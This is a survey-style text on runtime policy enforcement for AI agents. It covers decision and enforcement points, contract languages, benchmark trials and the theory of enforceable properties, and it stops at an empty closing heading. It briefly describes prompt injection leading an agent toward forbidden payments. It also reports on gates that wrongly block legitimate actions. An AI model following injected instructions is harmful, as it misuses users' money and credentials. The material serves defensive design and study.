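# Runtime policy enforcement in multi-agent systems: policy meshes, obligations and the limits of enforcing rules across distributed components

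## The parts of a policy layer for agents

Runtime policy enforcement means checking what a program tries to do while it runs, and stopping or changing any action that breaks a rule before it takes effect. Operating systems have done this for decades, for example by checking a program's permissions before it can open a file. Researchers and companies are now building the same kind of control for AI agents, because agents no longer just answer questions but also issue refunds, reserve seats, provision cloud servers and transfer money. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on one such control, describes a market of venture-funded platforms that record how a company's agents use tools and intervene when that use looks anomalous, with reported deployments in the thousands of agents.

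*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) adopts a broad definition from earlier work, in which an AI agent is a computational entity that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals. The agents that need a policy layer are a narrower class of programs, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is an ordinary function or service, such as a payment interface, and the model cannot run it directly. Instead, the model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as the supplier to pay and an amount of 1 credit. Conventional software around the model reads that text, runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next input. A multi-agent system joins several such agents, often with different roles such as planner and analyst. They exchange messages or share a memory,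 and may act on the same accounts and databases.

Between the text of a tool call and its execution there is a gap, and a policy layer sits in that gap.

### Instructions in a prompt and checks outside the model

The simplest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, such as "do not spend more than 10 credits a day". This makes a forbidden call less likely, often much less likely, but not impossible, because the instruction is only part of the text from which the model computes its output. The rest may include web pages, e-mails from suppliers and messages from other agents, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them, which is called prompt injection. Raza and colleagues cite work on a variant that spreads when one agent passes the malicious text to the next. Even without an attacker, randomness in the model's output means that the same prompt can produce a compliant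 call on one run and a violation on another.

Peng and Wu (2026) argue in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* that instructing an agent to stay within a budget or wait for a manager does not prevent it from making a payment. They see a related weakness in safety evaluations, monitoring and human review, which may catch a failure but do not define a condition that must hold when a payment goes through.

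A check outside the model evaluates the call, not the reasoning that led to it. In *Agenra* (2026), a language and runtime for authorizing agents' actions, the application installs the rules at the start of a task, and tool output cannot rewrite them. An injected instruction may still lead the model to attempt a forbidden payment, but the check blocks it. The guarantee is modest because the check catches only what somebody wrote a rule against, but it holds regardless of how the model behaves.

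*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. Its checks are small Python functions that inspect a call's arguments and the current contents of a database before the call runs. The paper tested them on a benchmark that grades an agent by the final state of that database. Blocking a bad call sometimes raised the success rate, because the call would have silently corrupted the data and left the agent unable to finish the task. This result depends on the kind of benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that a monitor may be worth having even where it lowers task success.

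### The purchasing example

Suppose that a company runs two purchasing agents for one team. The agents share a budget of 10 credits a day, and they have already spent 9 of today's credits. A payment to a new supplier needs a manager's approval. The finance office must receive a confirmation of every payment within an hour. (The budget figures come from Peng and Wu; in their version the two agents transfer money from different accounts of the same team.)

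These rules need different information. A simple cap, such as "no single payment above 10 credits", is stateless: the request contains everything needed to apply it. The budget rule is stateful. It refuses a payment when

$$\text{spent today} + \text{amount} > \text{daily limit},$$

and the first of those numbers appears nowhere in the request and changes with every payment. Facts of this kind make up the policy state: the changing facts that a rule consults, such as money spent, approvals given or permissions withdrawn. Policy state is usually a small part of what a company stores. It may sit in database tables, in counters or in the logs of some service, and Peng and Wu's definition is indifferent to which, so long as the rules can read it and the actions they govern keep it up to date.

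### One payment, step by step

One of the agents now produces a call to pay 1 credit to a supplier that the team has used before. The payment is a governed action, which means it must pass a policy check before it takes effect. The company may well leave other actions, such as reading a public web page, ungoverned. A component called the enforcement point intercepts the call, holds it back and turns it into a request in a standard form. In MasuGate, the prototype that Peng and Wu built, the request consists of a principal, an action, its arguments and an idempotency key. The key is an identifier that lets the system recognise a retry, so that it does not pay the supplier twice. The principal is the party whose authority the action rests on. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined the principal as the entity that receives authorizations,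 and therefore as the unit of accountability.

The enforcement point sends the request to the decision point, the component that evaluates the rules and returns a decision. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents that run inside other applications, treats this step as a function of four inputs:

$$d = D(t, a, \sigma, p), \qquad d \in \{\text{ALLOW}, \text{PROMPT}, \text{DENY}\}$$

Here $d$ is the decision, $t$ the tool, $a$ the arguments of the call, $\sigma$ the system's runtime state and $p$ the policy in force. The inputs do not include the model's stated reasons. If the policy needs facts that the request does not carry, the decision point looks them up in the policy state before deciding. For this payment, it finds that the team has spent 9 credits, the limit is 10 and the supplier is known.

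Four decisions cover most of what a policy layer does:

- **Allow**: the call goes ahead unchanged.
- **Deny**: the call does not run, and the agent receives a refusal in place of a result.
- **Modify**: the enforcement point changes the call first, for instance by removing a bank detail from a message, and then runs the changed version.
- **Escalate**: the call waits until a named human or role has decided on it.

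Not every system offers all four. PROMPT in *Agentao* is a form of escalation, but its function has no value for modification. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* found only two options in the published descriptions of commercial tools that it examined: the action proceeds, or it raises an alert and waits for a human. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has six, including deflecting an action and rolling one back. Rollback is a different kind of intervention because it repairs an effect that has already happened, which may be impossible once a payment has left the bank.

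Escalation also differs from the other three outcomes because it is not final. Peng and Wu treat it as an intermediate outcome that must later become an allow or a deny. The idea is older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they gain access to an object, so that somebody can judge whether the access is needed.

Our 1-credit payment brings the total to exactly 10, so the decision is to allow it. The payment service executes the call, and the policy state must be updated to show that the team has now spent 10 credits. Systems differ in how they link the execution to the update. *Agenra* deducts the quota and uses up any approval before the tool runs. MasuGate records the spending and the decision inside one protected interval, and never gives the agent a permission it could present later.

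The last part is the record. MasuGate stores the request, the identifiers of the policy and the rule, the values that the decision point read, the decision and the resulting change to the policy state. It also records denied requests. In order, these entries form a trace, the record of actions and results up to a given moment. Auditors need the trace, and so does the policy layer, because many rules depend on past events. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* distinguishes mediation, which is observing an action and deciding on it, from enforcement, which is interfering with it. An allowed payment involves only mediation, but the layer still needs to record it, because without a record of the first 10 credits it would have no grounds for refusing the eleventh.

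### Where the two points come from

The split between enforcement and decision comes from network management. In the 1990s, engineers were designing ways for an application to reserve bandwidth along a path of routers, and network operators wanted some control over who could reserve how much. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, a 1997 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a "policy decision point" and a "policy enforcement point". The finished version (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes how they interact. The enforcement point runs on the router. When a reservation request arrives, it queries the decision point, typically on a separate policy server, and accepts or refuses the reservation according to the answer. The framework also allows both points to run on the same router.

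*eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a general access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, brought the vocabulary into business software. OASIS credits the two terms to joint work by the IETF and the Distributed Management Task Force, and notes that an ISO standard has equivalents under other names. XACML adds further roles, including an administration point, where people write policies, and an information point, which supplies facts about the user, the resource or the surroundings. Besides permit and deny, XACML allows two other answers: "Indeterminate", which means that the evaluation failed, and "NotApplicable", which means that no policy covered the request. An enforcement point needs a default for both.

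OASIS justifies the separation on the practical ground that enforcement points come in many forms. One may be part of a web server, another part of a remote-access gateway or an e-mail program. Rewriting the same policy in each one's format would be wasteful, so XACML defines a common form for requests and answers and lets people write and analyse a policy without regard to where it will apply. The argument applies at least as strongly to agents. A purchasing agent may reach a payment service, a mailbox and a supplier database in a single task, and the company's rule about new suppliers stays the same even though each needs different interception code.

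### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

None of this helps if an agent can reach the payment service by another route. Complete mediation requires every governed action to pass an enforcement point before reaching its target. The term comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, whose principle the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A purchasing agent that has a general-purpose command line and the payment service's password breaks this condition, however good the rules are. A check that a caller can avoid by omitting information from its request also breaks it. Yavatkar and colleagues prevented this in routers by requiring the enforcement point to contact the decision point even when a request carries no policy information.

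An early version of the idea appears in a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the threat as a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run programs, and who uses them to switch off the controls. A barrier around the system does not stop such a user. Anderson's panel also had little faith in testing. Teams of hired attackers had succeeded in every known attempt, and the panel argued that even a failed attack would have left the security of the system unknown. An agent influenced by injected text is in much the same position as that user, because it has valid credentials and can compose new sequences of actions. The panel's doubts about testing also apply to a prompt that has so far withstood attacks.

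The answer to this threat was the reference monitor, a single mechanism through which every access has to pass. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* restates Anderson's three criteria for it: it must be invoked on every access, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify. The paper's own monitor is designed to meet these criteria. It checks every tool call and computes each decision from a single string, without a language model, so anyone can replay a past decision and get the same answer.

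Stateful rules make the first and third criteria harder to meet. Peng and Wu require mediation of every governed action and every change to the policy state that the rules read. If an administrator's script edits the spending table directly, the next budget check may use an incorrect figure even if it applies the correct rule. Their guarantee does not cover that case unless the script follows the same protocol as everything else.

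### Trusted and untrusted components

Peng and Wu state the trust assumption behind this kind of policy layer. Agents and the frameworks that run them are untrusted callers, while the policy layer and the services that hold policy state are trusted.

Treating an agent as untrusted means designing the system to hold up if any given call is mistaken or manipulated, even if the agent isn't hostile. The agent therefore may not supply the facts that determine whether its call is allowed. MasuGate takes even the time of day from the service that holds the state, since a caller that set its own clock could move a payment into tomorrow's budget. Identity needs the same care. Raza and colleagues warn that an attacker could steal a key or imitate a trusted agent and issue commands in its name, in which case the layer would apply the trusted agent's rules to the attacker.

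The trusted side includes more than the code that makes decisions. *Agenra* has a decision core written in Lean, a language for proving properties of code, and the deployed system runs the functions that its developers verified. Yet its list of trusted parts also includes the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data came from and the behaviour of the external tools. MasuGate likewise depends on the payment ledger to report spending correctly. If the ledger returned 7 instead of 9, a faultless decision point would approve too much. *Agenra* also relies on human reviewers. It verifies that an approval exists and has not been used before, but it does not check the reviewer's judgment, so in the purchasing example a manager who approves a fraudulent supplier still satisfies the rule.

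## Writing a rule as a contract that can be checked against an action

A decision point can apply a rule only if a program can evaluate it. The purchasing team's rules are still English sentences, and they leave questions open, such as what makes a supplier new or whether one message to the finance office can confirm two payments. Somebody has to settle these questions before a rule can become a contract, which is a machine-checkable statement of what an agent may or must do and what it may assume about its environment. Somebody also has to decide how much information the check needs. Checking the approval rule requires the request and the agent's earlier actions, while checking a rule about suspicious behaviour may require weighing the whole course of a task.

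### Rules about a single request

Two widely used languages for rules about single requests are Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, and Rego, the language of an open-source decision point called Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, the rule "no single payment above 10 credits" looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 10 };
```

The first line applies the rule to any payment by anyone, and `context` holds the details of the request. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and a single matching `forbid` overrides every matching `permit`, so adding this rule can only remove permissions. Rego policies are logical rules over structured data, and the enforcement point must be programmed to act on the result.

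Neither language keeps a record of earlier requests, so ten payments of 10 credits each would all pass the cap. Both could express the budget rule if another component supplied today's spending as an input. The limitation therefore comes more from what the check receives than from the grammar. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a case that separate permissions handle badly. An agent that may read a database and send e-mail can leak the data, even though neither step looks wrong on its own.

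### The three parts of an AgentSpec rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for attaching rules to events in an agent's run. In its syntax, the rule about new suppliers would read:

```
rule @inspect_new_supplier
trigger Pay
check !is_known_supplier
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger names an event, which may be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The predicates after `check` are true-or-false tests that must all hold for the rule to apply. The enforcement is the intervention, and AgentSpec has four general kinds: ask the user, stop, run a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the situation and choose what to do next. The language model option is the weakest, because it returns the decision to the kind of component the rule was meant to control.

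The rule is easy to read, but most of its content is in `is_known_supplier`, a function that somebody has to write. If the function compares names, a fraudster who registers under a familiar name will pass. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Their rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, because a new employee may also be called Bob.

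### Assumptions, guarantees and verdicts

An AgentSpec predicate can look up earlier events, but any logic about their order is then buried in that predicate's code. ContrAgent, a system that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe, puts this logic into the rule itself. Its contracts use temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, with operators such as $G$ (always), $F$ (eventually) and $U$ (until). A first attempt at the approval rule is:

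$$(\neg\,\text{payNew}\ \ U\ \ \text{approved})\ \lor\ G\,\neg\,\text{payNew}$$

In words, the agent makes no payment to a new supplier until an approval has arrived, and if none ever arrives, it never makes one. The confirmation rule, without its one-hour limit, becomes $G(\text{pay} \to F\,\text{confirm})$, which means that a confirmation eventually follows every payment.

Xiao and colleagues constructed four traces to show what a stateless check misses. Every call was legitimate on its own, and only the order, history or number of calls broke a rule. One trace had a refund before the required policy check, and another had a third transfer where the rule allowed two. ContrAgent caught all four. The traces were designed so that a stateless check would catch none, so the test shows that ContrAgent can express rules a stateless check can't, but it doesn't measure how often such violations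 occur.

Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent. The guarantee covers the agent's calls, their arguments and their number, while the assumption covers tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. In the purchasing example, the guarantee might be the formula above, and the assumption might be that every approval comes from a manager. If the agent pays a new supplier without approval, it has broken the guarantee. If the approval service returns an approval from an intern, the environment has broken the assumption.

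After each action, the monitor gives the contract $C$, with assumption $A$ and guarantee $G$, one of three verdicts on the trace so far, $u$:

$$[\![C]\!](u)=\begin{cases}\text{IDLE} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ can satisfy } A\\ \text{FAIL} & \text{if } A \text{ is still possible, but no continuation can satisfy } G\\ \text{ACTIVE} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

ACTIVE is compatible with unfinished business. A payment that still lacks its confirmation leaves the contract ACTIVE, because the confirmation may yet come.

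In the general theory of such contracts, a failed assumption releases the component from its guarantee. Following this rule in a policy layer would be dangerous because an invalid approval would free the agent to pay. ContrAgent blocks the event whether an assumption or a guarantee fails, and uses the distinction to report where the fault lies. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

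Each contract also specifies how to handle a forbidden call. The default is to block it, and the alternatives are to redirect it to a safer action or escalate it to a human. The agent receives a structured message that identifies the contract, explains the refusal and, where possible, gives the required next step.

### A monitor working through a trace

ContrAgent turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one action at a time. For the two formulas above, the automata need to store only whether an approval has arrived and whether a confirmation is outstanding. A separate counter holds the day's spending, and the monitor compares it with the limit of 10 credits. (The definition of ContrAgent's counters allows such a running total, though its published list of predicates has none for sums of money.) Suppose that a new day begins and one agent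 proposes six actions:

| Step | Proposed action | Outcome | Approval seen | Confirmation due | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay a known supplier 2 credits | passes | no | yes | 2 |
| 2 | Send the confirmation to finance | passes | no | no | 2 |
| 3 | Pay new supplier A 3 credits | blocked | no | no | 2 |
| 4 | Request approval for A, which the manager gives | passes | yes | no | 2 |
| 5 | Pay new supplier A 3 credits | passes | yes | yes | 5 |
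| 6 | Pay new supplier B 4 credits | passes | yes | yes | 9 |

No later action could repair the violation at step 3, so the verdict would be FAIL. The monitor rejects the call before it runs and removes it from the monitored trace, so the stored values don't change. The monitor can name the missing approval in its message to the agent, and the agent asks for it at step 4.

Step 6 should not have passed, because nobody approved supplier B. The formula requires an approval before the first payment to a new supplier and nothing after that. The refund rule in Xiao and colleagues' paper has the same form, so one policy check would permit any number of later refunds. One fix is to store the name of the approved supplier and compare it with the name in each payment. ContrAgent has a suitable predicate for this. *Agenra* avoids the problem by using up an approval when the agent acts on it.

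If the session ended after step 6, two payments would lack a confirmation. The violation is a missing action, so there is nothing to block. ContrAgent instead reminds the agent and records FAIL if no confirmation follows. A single message would satisfy the formula for both payments, although the company wanted one for each.

The spending column also has a gap, because ContrAgent's counters cover only one session and the team's second purchasing agent runs in another. If that agent had spent 4 credits in the meantime, the team's total would be 13, and neither monitor would have reported a violation.

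### Scoring a whole course of action

Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general form of rule, which can use facts from outside the agent's own trace and can return a degree of concern instead of a yes or no. Each policy $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \longrightarrow [0,1].$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ the path it has taken so far, $s^*$ the action it proposes and $\Sigma$ a store of facts shared by all of the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the function uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1.

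The purchasing company might use such a function to score payments for reliance on unverified information. Suppose it grades sources from 0 to 5 and gives a 4 to an e-mail asking for new bank details. The rule, modelled on the paper's policy for scoring possible data leaks, divides the highest grade on the path by 5, so a payment after that e-mail scores 4/5 = 0.8. The same payment without the e-mail scores 0. The approval contract treats the two payments alike because the manager approved both.

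A policy engine then combines the scores into one:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j).$$

If a second policy about unusually long tasks returns 0.3, the combined score is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86$. The company chooses the thresholds at which an action passes, pauses or fails.

The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Two policies that react to the same e-mail would count it twice. Small scores also add up, so ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues list this interaction among their open problems, the largest of which is calibration. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of such cases are violations, but checking this requires more labelled traces than anyone yet has. Their reference implementation, from the company Kyvvu, therefore uses the scores to indicate severity. The paper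 is conceptual and reports no experiments.

In practice, this approach may be a smaller step up from trace contracts than its notation suggests. The functions are deterministic, so once a company has fixed its thresholds, each outcome follows from a definite rule about the path and the shared facts, as it does with trace contracts. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be simple thresholds, which an engine can evaluate from a short summary of the path. The approach does add a way to weigh several weak signals against each other, and the shared store, where the spending of both purchasing agents could be counted together.

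### From a written policy to an executable rule

Most companies already have their policies in prose, and several recent systems use a language model to translate them. In ContrAgent, the model turns each sentence into a formula with blanks, and ordinary code fills the blanks from a fixed list of predicates. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. It also tests whether all contracts can hold at once. For example, it would report a conflict between a limit of five calls and a requirement for more than seven.

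Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof. A language model writes the policy as a Python function $p$, together with conditions that the function must meet. After asking the user about ambiguities and running automatically generated tests, the system uses a program verifier to prove

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before the function runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. This rules out many coding errors, but it compares one product of the model with another. If the model misunderstood "new supplier", the function and its conditions can share the misunderstanding. Where no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible reading itself. In the experiments, a language model also extracted the function's arguments from the agent's data at run time, so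 even a verified function could receive the wrong supplier status.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which translates a policy partly into code and partly into yes-or-no questions. Code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the tool records, while a separate model answers the questions about the conversation. The translation needed an explicit instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out just because nobody had discussed it. Without that instruction, a troubleshooting step about enabling roaming counted as complete if the customer was not travelling, even when nobody had asked whether they were.

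Translating an airline's policy produced 86 questions, and the system later dropped 17 of them. It drops a question if the answering model confidently reports a violation on more than 10% of the logged calls to a tool. This filter is meant to remove questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, but it doesn't consider which calls were actually wrong, so it could also remove a rule that agents often break.

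Human review is the usual safeguard, and its quality depends on whether people agree about what the policy means. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people independently judge 120 customer-service conversations against written policies. In 65% of cases they agreed on whether the agent had complied, and this rose to 74% after they met to align their criteria. Reviewers checking a rule that has been translated into a contract may have the same difficulty.

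### Incomplete contracts and contracts that follow the wording

A contract library can miss violations because nobody wrote the relevant rule. Of 260 labelled calls from JevAct's development runs, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those broke none of the translated questions. *Think Before You Act* attributes this to the questions encoding the company's policy, not the customer's request. For example, a booking can comply fully with an airline's policy but be for the wrong flight.

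Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran their contracts over 5,435 recorded traces of unsafe behaviour. The contracts caught 75.1% of them. Supplying the correct value of the most influential predicate raised this only to 75.4%, so most of the misses came from missing rules rather than misread events.

Translating a rule into a formula can also change its meaning. One rule in the same paper requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula printed next to it requires a confirmation before the first send and has no condition about reading. It would block a harmless, unconfirmed message from an agent that had read no untrusted content. It would also allow a message that was confirmed before the agent opened a malicious e-mail, which is the case the rule was meant to prevent.

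Even an accurate translation can produce odd results if every violation is treated as equally serious. The policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that reached the correct final state. When the rule was included, the share of tasks that the model completed correctly and without a violation in all four attempts was zero. When it was excluded, the share rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the benchmark's three domains. A company that stopped every run that broke this formatting rule would lose almost all of its successful runs.

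### What the trials found

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, on prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. It eliminated hazardous actions in ten categories of tasks for embodied agents, which control a robot or similar body, and kept driving agents within the law in every tested scenario. The checks took milliseconds. These figures do not include any harmless actions that the rules also stopped. The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. In the embodied tasks, about 96% of the cases its rules flagged were hazards, but the rules found only 71% of all hazards. In the driving tests, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

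The main live test of ContrAgent covers both sides of this trade-off. It used SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, with 40 tasks in each and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Success means completing a task that the procedure permits, and safety means refusing one that it forbids. Xiao and colleagues ran three trials per condition:

| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
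|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker agent model, safety under the prompted procedure fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Success fell to 68%, because blocking an action doesn't make the agent better at finding a permitted way to complete the task.

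This is strong evidence that a monitor can enforce a given set of rules with little downside. It is weaker evidence about translating rules into contracts, because SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form that ContrAgent could convert almost directly. The 98% is also hard to reconcile with the replay on recorded traces, where the same library caught only 54.7% of this model's unsafe runs. Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

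A second test, on prompt injection, replayed previously recorded runs of 22 models. ContrAgent's contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts used the benchmark's information about which targets were legitimate for each task, which a company would have to specify itself. Because the runs were replayed, the test could not show what an agent would have done after an action was blocked.

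Im's result on τ²-bench was much less favourable. The study ran 2,160 conversations, covering 90 airline and retail tasks with two agent models under four conditions, three times each. The first condition had no gates, Im's term for checks before the agent changes data. In the second, a language model checked each proposed change and recorded failures, but did not stop the change. The third gave the agent up to two chances to revise and then let the last draft through regardless, and only the fourth could block a change.

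In 11.1% of conversations without gates, agents changed data when the task called for no change. Im compared this condition with the fourth condition in eight statistical tests and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. The tendency most favourable to gates was in the airline tasks with the smaller model, where 11 matched pairs had a forbidden change only without gates and 4 only with them. In retail, the larger model tended to do worse with gates, losing 17 correct outcomes and gaining 4. There was little to prevent in retail, since only 2 of 240 ungated conversations contained a forbidden change.

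The traces suggest that the verifier's input was incomplete. It received a digest of recent messages, each cut to 800 characters, but 59% of retail tool results were longer than that. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950 and was cut off, so the verifier repeatedly rejected a legitimate change for lack of evidence. In another, a shortened message window left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity.

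ContrAgent's and Im's gates therefore differed in at least three ways that could explain the results. ContrAgent's gate used code to decide from complete tool records, and it could always refuse. Im's verifier was a language model that was given an incomplete digest, and it could refuse in only one condition. The benchmarks also differed, since τ²-bench's policies are written in prose that even human readers interpret differently.

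*Think Before You Act* helps to separate these explanations because it tested its gate on the same airline tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rose from 50% to 68% with the code checks alone, to 57% with the model's questions alone, and to 72% with both. Sending every change back once, regardless of merit, left success at 50%. These results suggest that exact checks on tool records matter more than a second model's opinion. They also suggest that the power to refuse matters less for task success than one might expect, since JevAct lets a proposal through unchecked once the agent has used up its two revisions.

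However, the comparison rests on a single run of 50 tasks, and the pattern did not hold for every agent. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change, or a random selection, helped as much as the full gate. Im chose to report the planned experiment without repairing the verifier, so it is unknown how much of the missing effect came from the truncated digest. The most direct test would be to repeat Im's trial with the complete tool results.

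## Which rules can be enforced before an action takes effect

ContrAgent could block an unapproved payment but only remind the agent about a missing confirmation. This difference comes from the logical form of the two rules, so better engineering would not have removed it. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely which forms of rule a check can enforce before an action takes effect, and recent work extends their results to AI agents.

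### Safety and liveness

The approval and budget rules are safety properties, which means that every violation appears at some finite point in the trace and nothing later can repair it. If an agent pays supplier A without approval, an approval the next morning doesn't undo the violation. Without its one-hour limit, the confirmation rule would be a liveness property. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the agent could still confirm it at the next step, so no finite trace proves a violation.

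Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, give the standard definitions. Let $P$ be the set of traces that comply with a rule, including infinite ones, because a program may run indefinitely. Write $u \preceq \sigma$ if the finite trace $u$ is a beginning of $\sigma$. The rule is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P\;\; \exists\, u \preceq \sigma\;\; \forall \tau \succeq u:\;\; \tau \notin P,$$

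so that every violating trace has a finite beginning with no compliant continuation. It is a liveness property if

$$\forall u\;\; \exists\, \tau \succeq u:\;\; \tau \in P,$$

so that every finite trace has at least one compliant continuation. Some rules are neither. "Stay within the budget and eventually confirm every payment" is an example, because overspending is beyond repair but a missing confirmation never is.

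Whether a rule is a safety property doesn't depend on how much harm a violation causes. For example, a rule that every e-mail must begin with a greeting is a safety property, but a rule that the agent must eventually report a gas leak is not.

### Schneider's argument

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) established the basic limit. Its monitor observes each step that a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break the rule. That decision can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or might have done instead. A gate that checks an agent's actions before they take effect has the same limit because nobody can read the model's tool calls in advance.

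The argument has three premises. Let $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that the monitor accepts the run $\sigma$.

The monitor examines only one run, so it can't enforce a rule unless each run obeys or breaks that rule regardless of what happens in other runs. Some confidentiality rules don't meet this condition. Suppose the company forbids its agent to reveal a planned merger through its choice of suppliers. The monitor can't tell from a single log whether the agent did so, because the answer depends on which suppliers the agent would have chosen if no merger were planned. Schneider similarly notes that whether information flows from one program variable to another depends partly on their values in other possible runs.

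The monitor also can't count on a later repair, because the run may end at any moment. If a finite trace $u$ is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to stop the program there, and it will never accept a longer run that begins with $u$:

$$\neg \hat P(u) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg \hat P(u\sigma) \quad \text{for every continuation } \sigma.$$

Finally, a monitor that rejects a run must do so after a finite number of steps. If $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$, then

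$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i]) \quad \text{for some } i.$$

Every forbidden run therefore has a finite beginning that the monitor rejects and that has no acceptable continuation, which is the definition of a safety property.

Schneider illustrates the limit with an online seller. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver. It can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting altogether. Agent gates usually refuse a single action and let the agent continue, rather than halting it. But Schneider found that letting a monitor notify the program of a violation, so that it can try something else, doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

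The result also holds in only one direction, because a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the passage of time causes it, so a monitor cannot prevent it by halting the program. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it.

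### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave the monitor more power. Their edit automata can suppress an action, insert one, or hold an action back and release it later. Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, define such an automaton by its states $Q$, its actions $\Sigma$ and a function

$$\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q \times \Sigma^*,$$

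which takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a new state and a sequence of actions to carry out. If the sequence is just the proposed action, nothing changes. An empty sequence suppresses the action, and a longer one inserts something. In their main example, an Android app must release the phone's media player before it stops. If the app tries to stop without doing so, the automaton emits "release" and then "stop".

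An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule by holding back each payment until the confirmation arrives. Suppose that the agent proposes three actions:

| Proposed action | Carried out now | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier | nothing | pay |
| Look up the delivery date | nothing | pay, look up |
| Send the confirmation | pay, look up, confirm | nothing |

If the confirmation never comes, the payment doesn't happen and the rule still holds. The automaton also withholds the lookup because it must reproduce a compliant trace in its original order.

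This technique covers what Ligatti and colleagues called renewal properties. A rule belongs to this class if an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings comply. Whenever the trace so far complies, the automaton can safely release the actions it has held back. All safety properties and some liveness properties qualify. Even an edit automaton cannot enforce "The agent eventually stops making payments for good", because every finite trace complies with it, including the beginnings of a run in which the payments never stop.

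Holding back an agent's action is difficult because the action then returns no result. The agent expects a reply from the payment service, so the automaton would have to simulate a successful payment. Khoury and Hallé quote a caveat from Ligatti and colleagues about a program that sends an e-mail and then acts on the reply. A monitor can't simulate sending the e-mail, wait for a real reply and then undo the e-mail. In the purchasing example, the finance office may want the bank's transaction number in the confirmation. That number doesn't exist until the payment has run, so the agent would wait for the payment while the automaton waited for the confirmation.

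Monitors that edit are also harder to combine than Schneider's, which can run side by side and together enforce all their rules. Riganelli and colleagues describe two Android enforcers that work correctly alone but not together. One inserts "stop the media player" when an app closes, and the other inserts "release the media player". If the release comes first, the player no longer accepts the stop command and the app throws an error. They checked 25 Android enforcers and found further cases of interference. Their method checks a set of enforcers before activation. The usual fix gives one enforcer priority at run time, which may leave the other's rule unenforced.

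### Events that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe

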